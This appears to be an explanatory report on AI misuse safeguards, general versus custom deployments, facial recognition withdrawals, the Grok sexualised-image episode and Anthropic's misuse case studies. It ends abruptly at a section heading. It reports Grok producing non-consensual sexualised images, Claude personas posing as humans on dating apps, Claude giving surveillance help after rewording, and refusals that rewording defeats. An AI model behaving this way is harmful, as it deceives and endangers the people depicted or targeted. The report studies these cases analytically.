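# Does Restricting General Access to AI While Allowing Custom Deployments Reduce Misuse?

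## What are general access and bespoke deployment, and when could separating them reduce misuse?

*General access* means use of a model through a public app or a standard developer account, under the provider's default rules and safeguards. A *bespoke deployment* (or custom deployment) is a model or service that a provider supplies to one customer, with terms, safeguards, tuning or infrastructure specific to that customer. A bank, a hospital or an army, for example, can negotiate looser or tighter safeguards, extra training on its own data, or separate machines. IBM said in 2020 that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software, but that wording did not by itself rule out custom work.

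Providers often refuse the public something that they allow, or nearly allow, under custom terms. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, according to its *Covered Models*. This is an example of *trusted access*, in which customers who pass identity or purpose checks get a more capable or less restricted model. Such a split might reduce total misuse, or it might mostly move misuse into the custom channel.

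The idea predates current models. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that, instead of either publishing a model or withholding it entirely, a developer can keep it on its own servers and let people use it remotely, with limits on what they can do. One of his early examples was a Google image service whose face recognition worked only on a fixed set of celebrities, and only for customers Google approved. Shevlane distinguished limits built into the software from limits built into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and reject anyone who wants a diagnosis tool. In these terms, a provider offering a less restricted custom deployment relaxes some software limits because it trusts the procedural ones.

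### How a model reaches its users

A provider has roughly five controls against misuse. A *refusal* is the model declining a request because of its training. A *classifier* is a separate automated system that blocks or flags prompts or outputs. Identity checks establish who the customer is. Monitoring means storing traffic for a while and looking for patterns in it. Contract terms include the *usage policy*, which is the provider's published rules on what its models may be used for, and any additional terms negotiated with a particular customer. Refusals alone are a weak control. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, warned that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply once an adversary rewords them.

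The provider of a public app controls nearly all of this and also stores the conversations. Anthropic already retained inputs and outputs on its consumer plans before it tightened retention for business customers in June 2026. But the provider usually doesn't know who the user is. Anthropic asks for a government ID, and sometimes a selfie, only in "a few use cases", according to *Identity verification on Claude*.

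The standard API (application programming interface), through which a developer's software sends prompts to a model, is much the same from the provider's side. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company also asks for identity or business registration documents for certain products and models.

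Providers start to loosen controls in enterprise contracts. Approved customers can get *zero data retention*, which means the provider discards prompts and outputs after processing each request. Classifiers still run, but they assess each interaction separately, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for keeping their own users within its policies. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its strongest models by default. As of November 2026, it was offering eligible customers a temporary exemption on the Fable models for internal business applications, but its usage policy and real-time classifiers still applied.

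Many businesses never deal with the developer at all. They rent the model from a cloud company, and then two firms share the provider's role. The big three clouds divide it differently:

- Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. It does not pass that data to the companies that made the models.
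- Google logs every prompt and response for the Claude and OpenAI models that it designates "Advanced AI", and customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic. For its own ordinary models Google logs only suspicious prompts, and by default it exempts customers who signed a Master Agreement instead of accepting the online terms.
- At Microsoft Foundry, real-time filters read the traffic and Microsoft may take a sample of suspicious prompts for review. OpenAI does not see them.

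*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Refusals are the control most at risk because they come from training, and more training can wear them away. Microsoft puts fine-tuned models behind the same real-time filters as the originals and tests each one for harmful responses, recording only whether the customer may deploy it. AWS takes a lighter approach to customised versions of its own Nova models. It may run classifiers on them, but *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* rules out human review in that process and any storage of prompts or outputs.

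Government installations vary the most. Some are ordinary cloud services in a secure facility. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment where OpenAI keeps its trained refusals, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has security-cleared staff involved. Others are *air-gapped*, meaning the machines have no connection to outside networks. Google sells such a system. It provides the generative models only as a service it operates, customers may not download them, and the contract includes Google's ordinary list of prohibited uses. Where the service lets a customer switch off the safety filters, the customer alone is responsible for the output. A different Google product, a Gemini machine on the customer's premises, needs a constant internet link so Google can verify that the software is intact. An air-gapped system can't have this link,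 so any monitoring depends on people in the building.

Individual contracts depart from it, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Channel | Refusals | Classifiers | Identity checks | Monitoring | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Kept | Kept | For some uses | Kept | Standard |
| Standard API | Kept | Kept | For some products and models | Kept, often 30 days | Standard |
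| Enterprise contract | Kept | Usually kept | Company known, its staff mostly not | Reduced, or shared with the customer | Negotiated |
| Cloud resale | Kept | Mostly kept; some customers may switch filters off | Mainly by the cloud company | By the cloud company; the developer may see nothing | Cloud's and developer's |
| Fine-tuned model | May weaken | Usually kept | As in the channel that hosts it | Ranges from full to nothing stored | As in the channel that hosts it |
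| Government or air-gapped | Depends on the deal | Depends on the deal | Customer known | Provider's cleared staff, or the customer itself | Negotiated |

As deployments in the table become more bespoke, providers check customers' identities more thoroughly but monitor their use less closely.

### What counts as misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that the term is political because people disagree about what is harmful, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. NIST's draft is narrower. It covers deliberate harm to public safety or national security, and counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already existed.

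Under this definition, misuse depends on intent and harm, not on whether a use breaks the provider's rules. A *contractual exception* is a term in one customer's contract that permits what the usage policy forbids to others. If misuse meant breaking the rules, a provider could lower its misuse count by granting more exceptions. Under the definition used here, a security service that uses a model to persecute a minority is misusing it even if its contract allows the work.

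Harm can turn up in the custom channel by three routes.

*Displacement* occurs when misuse that a provider blocks in one channel continues in another. For example, a fraud gang that loses its chatbot accounts might register a shell company and buy a business subscription. It could also switch to a rival supplier or to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters people can download and run without the provider's involvement. Few controls still work once the gang is using an open-weight model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

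In an *account takeover*, an outsider uses a legitimate customer's credentials or access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported, without giving a count, that some recent misuse attempts had involved stolen or misappropriated enterprise credentials.

*Authorised-customer misuse* is harm done by the approved customer itself, with the access it was given.

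These routes need to be distinguished because they require different remedies. Careful vetting should catch the shell company, but it does nothing about a stolen password, since the account's real owner passed the check honestly. In that case, the provider needs to notice unusual activity on the account. Neither measure helps much against an approved agency that intended the misuse from the start and uses its own login. For that, the provider needs to be able to see the agency's work, have a contract that forbids the misuse, and be willing to cut off a paying customer. The routes can also overlap. If a fraudster loses a chatbot account and then buys a stolen company login, the case involves both displacement and account takeover, and a fair count includes it once.

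### The case for the split and the case against

Separating general access from bespoke deployment could reduce misuse without shutting out legitimate users, whom filters struggle to identify. AWS notes that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts reviewing threatening messages. A provider that refuses such material to everyone blocks the analysts along with stalkers. Removing the capability from the model could also make it useless to legitimate researchers, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which suggests checking permission only when a user tries to use a dangerous capability. In computer security, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests that developers could give vetted defenders privileged access, but it leaves the detailed criteria for sorting customers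 to later research. Providers can also hold known customers liable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems only through arrangements with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that each use is "traceable to an accountable party". A bank that signs a contract is easier to identify and has more to lose than most holders of free accounts. The argument is plausible but rests mostly on incentives, and none of these works measures whether customers selected this way misuse models less.

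However, the customers who could do the most damage often get the weakest safeguards and the least scrutiny. Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to turn Microsoft's filters partly or fully off, or to modify abuse monitoring. Google lists a model called Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), and by default it exempts Master Agreement customers from human review of their logs even for that model. The logs needed to trace misuse may therefore be held by the customer responsible for it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest screening users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and entities under US trade restrictions. Most governments and large companies would pass this screen, yet one of Anderljung and Hazell's own examples of misuse is a government that used facial recognition and predictive policing against a minority population.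 These customers have staff, data and sometimes legal powers that a lone user lacks, so one case of misuse can do far more damage. Liability may also deter them less than it appears to on paper, because the provider has to discover the breach and then be willing to act against a large account.

### Counting the harm

Both arguments can be right at once, so it helps to have a way of adding them up. Suppose a provider tightens general access and leaves a custom channel open. Then:

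> Change in harm = N − S(1 − b·w − o·v)

S is the misuse that the new limits stop in general access. Of this, a share b moves to custom access and a share o moves to other suppliers, including open-weight models. The weights w and v give the harm per case after each move, relative to the harm before, so a weight of 1 means the case is equally harmful. N is new harm that exists only because the custom terms are looser. A negative result means the split reduced misuse.

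Misuse by authorised customers falls mostly under N, because a government agency with a special contract would probably never have run its programme through a public chatbot. Displacement falls under b and o. Account takeover falls under b if the provider had already blocked the intruder, and under N if the special access attracted them.

In an invented example, there are 100 cases of misuse a year before the change, all in general access and each doing one unit of harm. The limits stop 70 of them. Of those 70, 20 move to custom access, where each does three times the harm, 15 move to other suppliers and do the same harm as before, and 35 end altogether. N is zero.

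- Still in general access: 30 cases, 30 units
- Moved to custom access: 20 cases at 3 units, 60 units
- Moved to other suppliers: 15 cases at 1 unit, 15 units

Total harm rises from 100 to 105, even though the number of cases falls from 100 to 65. With b at 20/70 and o at 15/70, the formula also gives a change of −(70 − 60 − 15), or +5. A provider that looked only at its public app would see misuse drop by 70% and conclude that the policy had worked.

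The result depends on w. The split breaks even at w = 2.75, where the 20 displaced cases do 55 units of harm, as much as the limits saved. With w = 1, the total falls to 65. It would fall further if custom access were better guarded than general access, since good monitoring and quick cutoffs by the provider can bring w below 1. There is no general reason to expect one value over another. According to NIST's draft, misuse risk depends partly on an attacker's motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model, so w will differ between a spammer with a business account and an intruder inside a defence contractor. N can also cancel the gain. At w = 1 the split saves 35 units, and a single approved customer running a large enough operation could do that much harm.

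Few of these quantities are easy to observe. A provider can count the requests it blocks, but that count doesn't measure S, the harm prevented, because a blocked request may have come from someone who was only curious or who reworded it and tried again. The provider can't see where banned users go next, so o is almost completely hidden. Under zero data retention, much of b and N is hidden too.

The formula compares the split with leaving general access as it was, but a provider could also refuse the same uses to every customer, including those with custom contracts. In the example, that would leave 45 units of harm if the 20 users who moved to custom access gave up, and 65 if they all went to other suppliers and did no more harm there than before. Both are below the split's 105, which would fall to 65 only if w were 1. On harm alone, refusing everyone looks hard to beat. But the formula doesn't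 count the work that the police analyst or the security team could no longer do. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the risk that a restriction cuts legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse, and it is the main reason to keep a custom channel open.

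## What happened when companies stopped selling general facial recognition but kept custom contracts?

Facial recognition companies tried this approach years before anyone applied it to chatbots. Between 2018 and 2022, Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each refused to sell face-matching software to some or all general customers, but each kept a narrower route open. Police use did not fall afterwards, at least in Britain, which has the best figures. Searches of the national police database there have risen about ninefold since 2021. Because the software behind those searches came from a company that never withdrew, the rise is only limited evidence about the effect of the restrictions.

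### Google's celebrity service

In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud division would not offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had worked through the technology and policy questions. Less than a year later it launched the celebrity recognition service that Shevlane later cited. Two Google product managers described the service's limits in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019). Google manually reviewed each customer to confirm that it was an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, and had an approved use for professionally produced video. The software could recognize a fixed list of several thousand actors and athletes, who could ask Google to remove them. Customers couldn't add anyone to the list, even for private use.

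That last restriction probably did the most to prevent misuse, because it would keep the harm small even if the vetting failed. A film studio that wanted to track a union organiser might well pass the review by hiding its purpose, and a thief with the studio's password wouldn't face a review at all, but neither could make the software recognise the organiser.

Google paid the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess the plan, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) warned that Google had "limited insight" into what customers did with the service and so would find it hard to tell whether they were following the terms. It recommended regular conversations with customers about real uses. It also warned that an approved customer could do harm using only the faces on the list. For example, a government might press a broadcaster to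 find and remove footage of politically active celebrities. If Google turned a customer away, a provider with weaker controls might serve it instead. BSR assessed the service's design, so its report doesn't show how much misuse followed. Google Cloud scheduled the image version of the service to shut down in September 2025.

### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

The argument over IBM depends on a technical distinction. Face-matching software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and computes how similar two templates are. The operator sets a threshold, and the software discards any pair that scores below it.

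*One-to-one* matching makes a single comparison to check whether people are who they claim to be, as phones and some airport gates do. *One-to-many* matching compares one face with every template in a database to identify the person, who doesn't have to cooperate or even know. IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* associates one-to-many matching with policing, and lists searching for missing children and identifying suspects as good uses.

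The same software also makes more mistakes in one-to-many matching than in one-to-one checks. If *f* is the chance that two different people's templates score above the threshold, and the database holds *n* people, a search for someone who isn't in it returns about *n* × *f* wrong people on average. With a hypothetical *f* of one in a million, a one-to-one check would accept an impostor once in a million attempts, while a single search of 16 million faces would return about 16 strangers. The UK's Police National Database is about that size, with over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Police can raise the threshold to get fewer strangers, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for.

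Police run one-to-many searches in two main ways. In *retrospective* recognition, an officer searches a database of custody photos for a face from a still image, perhaps from a security camera. In *live* recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist.

### IBM's withdrawal and its work for the Home Office

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. A spokesperson told Axios that IBM would stop marketing, selling and updating the products but would support existing clients as needed (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Krishna didn't define "general purpose"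 or mention custom contracts in the letter, which the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints in full.

Three months later, IBM was more specific about its concerns. It asked the US Commerce Department to restrict exports of the systems "most likely to be used in mass surveillance systems", meaning one-to-many systems (Shepardson, 2020, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*). According to Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology*, IBM wanted controls on the high-resolution cameras and the matching algorithms, limits on some governments' purchases of large-scale computing parts, and the strictest rules for countries with a record of abuse.

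Meanwhile IBM was working for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. In 2009 it had signed a seven-year deal to build a database of face and fingerprint images for British passports, according to a company release, *IPS and IBM Sign 7-year National Biometric Identity Service Contract* (2009). In August 2020, two months after Krishna's letter, the trade press reported a £7 million extension of an existing contract, which the ministry had awarded without competition. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* described the work as an interface through which police could search several databases, including by face. The matching algorithm would be the one already in the Police National Database.

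The larger contract came in 2023. Home Office (2023) records list an award to IBM of up to £54.7 million before tax, for five years from June 2023 with an option on three more. IBM was to run a "matcher platform", the computing system that takes in a search, sends it to the matching software and returns the result. The ministry divided the project into five stages:

1. Take over the existing platform and its fingerprint services for the police.
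2. Add the remaining kinds of police fingerprint search.
3. Move immigration fingerprints and faces to the platform, which would also prepare for police face matching.
4. Move other face collections, including the passport office's, and reuse the same face algorithm.
5. Provide face matching for law enforcement.

IBM took over an existing Home Office platform from Fujitsu, which had supplied it since 2018, ID Tech Wire reported. IBM doesn't appear to supply the matching algorithm. The Home Office plans to use one from the French company Idemia in its new national face-matching service, according to its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025). The ministry calls that service "strategic facial matching", and the same phrase appears in stage three of IBM's contract. So IBM most likely builds and runs the system around Idemia's software, though neither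 document states this explicitly.

The ministry also kept paying for older IBM products. Home Office (2024) records show a £6 million deal to support and maintain IBM software in its biometric systems until April 2026.

### The dispute over the contract

IBM's critics learned of the 2023 contract from the journalist Mark Wilding, who reported both their objections and the company's defence in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti said that the company still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform was not a mass surveillance tool. It would help police and immigration staff identify suspects from stored photos and fingerprints, but it could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

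Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many recognition is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over George Floyd's memory to win a contract.

IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its 2020 letter, since a system built for one ministry isn't a product that any developer can buy. Before it withdrew any products, the company had also argued that the same technology should face different rules depending on who uses it. Its export proposals were aimed at governments with bad records, not at Britain.

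The weakness in the defence is that IBM changed which uses it considered dangerous. In September 2020 it identified one-to-many matching as the danger, but stage five of the contract is one-to-many matching for the police. By 2023 the company was distinguishing live video from still images and treating searches of stored photos as acceptable. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* noted that IBM had still not specifically defined "general purpose", and suggested that a late definition might look like moving the goalposts.

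Amnesty's position also has a drawback, because it would forbid using facial recognition to search for a murder suspect as well as for protesters. British courts have not imposed such a ban. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police's use of the technology had breached privacy rights and equality law, but the force later resumed using it.

The risk of misuse depends more on what the customer can do with a system than on whether the system is general purpose. Google's custom service was much weaker than an ordinary face-matching API because the customer could search only for celebrities. The Home Office's custom system is more powerful than an ordinary API because it comes with a database of millions of people who can't opt out, and its users can detain the people they find. A pledge to sell only custom systems is therefore a poor guide to how much harm those systems could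 do.

### Where Amazon and Microsoft drew the line

Amazon and Microsoft restricted facial recognition for particular customers. In June 2020 Amazon banned US police departments from using the face comparison feature of Rekognition, its image analysis service, in criminal investigations. The ban was meant to last a year, but Amazon extended it indefinitely and told Wilding in 2023 that it was still in force.

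That wording doesn't cover Rekognition's many features besides face comparison, or agencies that investigate crime but are not police departments. Amazon also let anti-trafficking groups continue to use the service to find victims. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project to use Rekognition to search images and video for nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach of the moratorium. This may be right, since the disclosure didn't mention face comparison, but outsiders couldn't check which features the FBI switched on.

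Microsoft also announced in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. When Wilding asked in 2023, the company cited a policy against use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US". That wording doesn't cover federal agencies or foreign police forces.

In 2022 Microsoft went further and required new customers everywhere to apply, describing their intended use, before they could identify or verify faces. Existing customers had a year to apply. Face detection, which finds whether a picture contains a face, stayed open to all. Microsoft later built a similar approval process for its language-model filters.

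Microsoft had already stopped buying minority stakes in facial recognition firms in March 2020, after a controversy over a deployment of the technology on Israel's border with the West Bank. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that Microsoft's venture arm preferred commercial relationships that gave it "greater oversight and control". A supplier can write more into a sales contract than a small shareholder can demand. But it may not check what the customer then does, and BSR's comment about Google's limited insight suggests that it often can't.

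### Did police use fall?

British police ran far more face searches after the withdrawals than before. The table shows the number of retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The first two rows come from Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* and the last two from its *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*. Both articles drew on freedom of information requests. The 2021 figure is an upper limit, based on the statement that searches more than tripled in 2022.

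| Year | Retrospective searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Under about 28,500 |
| 2022 | Just over 85,000 |
| 2023 | 138,720 |
| 2024 | 252,798 |

The rise seems to have continued. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* put the number at about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. Live recognition has also spread. According to POST, police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, and 13 of the 43 forces there were using live recognition by March 2026. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *England* (2026) that London's Metropolitan Police first used live recognition at a protest in May 2026.

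These figures count all searches, whether for a rapist or for a journalist's source, so they don't measure how much misuse there was.

The growth in police searches also doesn't show that other suppliers filled a gap left by the four companies, because there was hardly a gap to fill in Britain. UK forces mainly buy from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, and the police database already had face search before 2020. A more ordinary explanation for the growth is that the Home Office upgraded the database's search software in 2021. Home Office tests a year later found seven times as many correct matches, so officers had a better reason to run searches.

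The United States would be a fairer test, since the Amazon and Microsoft bans applied there, but it has no comparable national count. Clearview AI, which searches photographs it has collected from the web, kept selling to police when Amazon and Microsoft stopped. Its founder said in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. Police forces that lost Rekognition could therefore have switched to Clearview, but this doesn't show that any did.

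Measuring the effect of the withdrawals would require data on how many police departments used the four companies' products in early 2020, what those departments bought next, and how use changed in similar places where sales continued. That comparison is missing, so we don't know the previous section's S (the misuse that the restriction stopped) or o (the share that moved to other suppliers). Because the market had several established sellers, o is probably not small.

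The same reasoning weakens the criticism of IBM. Fujitsu had run the matcher platform before IBM, and the Home Office awarded the 2023 contract through a competitive procedure. If IBM had not bid, another company would probably have built much the same system. IBM may therefore have had little effect on the amount of harm, either by taking this contract or by leaving the general market.

### Harm inside the police system

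The most detailed evidence of harm concerns the existing Police National Database, which runs on Cognitec's software. It shows that harm can occur in a custom government system, but Cognitec had not withdrawn from the general market.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that forces complained about getting fewer leads and that the chiefs reversed the change the next month. Later tests showed that at some settings the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white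 women.

Faced with the trade-off calculated above, the police chose more leads. Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in a written reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), that a trained user and an investigating officer assess every possible match, and that police must treat it as intelligence and make further enquiries before acting. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but two months later, according to POST, retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man.

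The threshold decision is at most a borderline case of misuse as defined here. The chiefs wanted to catch suspects and accepted a known risk to innocent people, which was higher for some groups than others, but harming people was not their purpose. A count of deliberate misuse would therefore exclude the decision, though people who were falsely matched might reasonably find that odd.

A clearer worry is that approved users find new purposes for a system once they have it. Police searches of the passport database rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge*. Searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024. There were fewer of these than custody searches, but the passport database includes people who have never been arrested, and campaigners called the searches a breach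 of privacy. Stages three to five of IBM's contract would put immigration, passport and police face matching on one platform. This could remove some practical obstacles to police searches of passport photos, though it wouldn't give police any new legal right to make them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular engagement with the Home Office and the police. The regulator also had legal powers, so a software supplier relying on a contract clause might not have found out any sooner.

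### The Home Office system in late 2026

Police face matching, the last stage of the 2023 plan, is not yet in general use. The Home Office had expected its replacement algorithm to start work in 2026. In March the minister said police would test the new system in the coming months, but gave no date for a wider launch. By November the date had slipped, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces could begin using the new algorithm "from next year". The immigration side may also be running late. Home Office (2026) staff guidance from August still named the old immigration and asylum system as the store of immigration faces, although that database could remain in place after a new algorithm takes over the matching.

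The ministry reports that the new algorithm is highly accurate and free of bias. The minister was more careful in March, saying tests had shown that police can use it "at settings with no statistically significant bias". The police choose the settings, and a choice of setting brought the bias back in 2024.

The government now plans to regulate the users directly. A new law would require police to use the technology proportionately, and a watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using it. Unlike the companies' pledges, these limits would apply whichever supplier won the contract. The Home Secretary has also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether retrospective searches have led to wrongful arrests, and its work could produce the first official estimate of that harm.

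## How much misuse do limits on general access stop?

Limits on a public AI service can stop much of the misuse where a company applies them. The clearest evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Around New Year 2026, about half of the images Grok posted on the social network X showed people in minimal clothing. Two weeks later, after X had begun restricting Grok, fewer than a tenth did. But Grok's own app and website kept producing such images, so misuse of Grok as a whole probably fell by less. Anthropic has published a good deal about the misuse of Claude it catches, but not what share of misuse its refusals, classifiers and bans prevent.

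### Grok's image limits

Grok has an account on X. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask the account to alter it, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photos. Because the results were public, outsiders could count them, unlike those made in private chats.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000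 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated that 65% of the images from that period, or about three million, were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children.

The non-profit's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The non-profit also didn't look at what users had asked for, so its estimate combines altered photos of real people with pictures made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. Some of the people shown may also have consented, so neither estimate strictly measures misuse, though a large part of each must be misuse.

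X restricted the account in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop Grok undressing real people, and these applied to paying users as well (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, has the best before-and-after figures. In its sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards.

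These figures allow a rough estimate of the total effect on X. The paywall alone would have cut the number of images by 78% if verified users kept making them at the same rate and nobody subscribed to regain access. If the share showing people in minimal attire also fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have dropped to about 4% of its former level (0.22 × 10/53).

That probably gives the limits too much credit. The undressing requests were a craze, which might have faded anyway. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and several governments had opened investigations, which may have scared some users off. There was no similar platform without limits to compare X with. The low reading also comes from the days when X was only just announcing its wider ban. A paywall reduces the number of images but has no obvious effect on what they show, so X had probably switched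 on some filters before the announcement. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis by then but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The bigger problem is that the limits covered only the Grok account on X. After the paywall took effect on X, people could still make pictures in the standalone Grok app without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). AI Forensics found much more explicit material on the app and website than on X, and people could still use Grok to make sexualised images on 20 January.

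Nine journalists tested Grok's private chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), using photos of themselves. dev.ua reported that Grok fulfilled 45 of their 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, including 31 where the journalists had warned that the person in the photo was vulnerable. In a later round it fulfilled 29 of 43 (67%), while OpenAI, Google and Meta systems refused comparable requests, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The difference between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance.

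These tests show that Grok would still comply in private, but not how many people asked it to. Nobody outside xAI has before-and-after counts for the app and website, so outsiders can't tell how many users moved there from X. The app and website are also general access, so S in the earlier formula, the misuse that limits stop across all general access, is smaller than the figures from X suggest.

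### What Claude refused

Evidence on Claude's refusals comes mainly from case studies that Anthropic chose itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved surveillance by people Anthropic linked to governments, and for four of these it describes what Claude refused.

| Operation | Refused | Not refused |
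|---|---|---|
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software |
| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | One user's request for a weekly report on suppressing dissent | After further prompting, guidance naming 10 citizens to target; another user's work over many sessions |
| A China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Planning and translating an attempt to recruit informants |
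| An Iranian developer of tools for spying on people | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests | Much of the work that looked harmless piece by piece |

Claude mostly refused when the harm was plain from the request. Surveillance software is harder to recognise, since a tool for collecting social media data looks much the same whether a marketing firm or a secret police force ordered it. Anthropic also found a network of dating apps that claimed to be fully human but ran more than 4,700 Claude personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because a single conversation looked like ordinary role-play. Under the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, a model trained to refuse all such requests would also turn away many honest developers.

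These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Anthropic selected them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found and said they were not typical. They leave out anyone who asked for, say, a dossier on a neighbour and gave up after a refusal, which makes refusals look less effective than they are. People Anthropic never noticed are also missing, and that makes its safeguards look more effective. The nine-out-of-ten figure describes only one operation, whose operator still ended up with working tools.

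Classifiers can make misuse less harmful even when they don't prevent it, a benefit that a count of cases would miss. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's biological classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. It didn't accuse the researcher of intending harm, so this may not have been misuse as defined here, but the classifiers would restrict someone who did intend harm in the same way.

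Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers narrow, to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential, not to judge the motives of trained scientists. In two other cases, researchers used Claude largely unimpeded to design new venom compounds and toxins, work that could lead to medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

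### The 832 banned accounts

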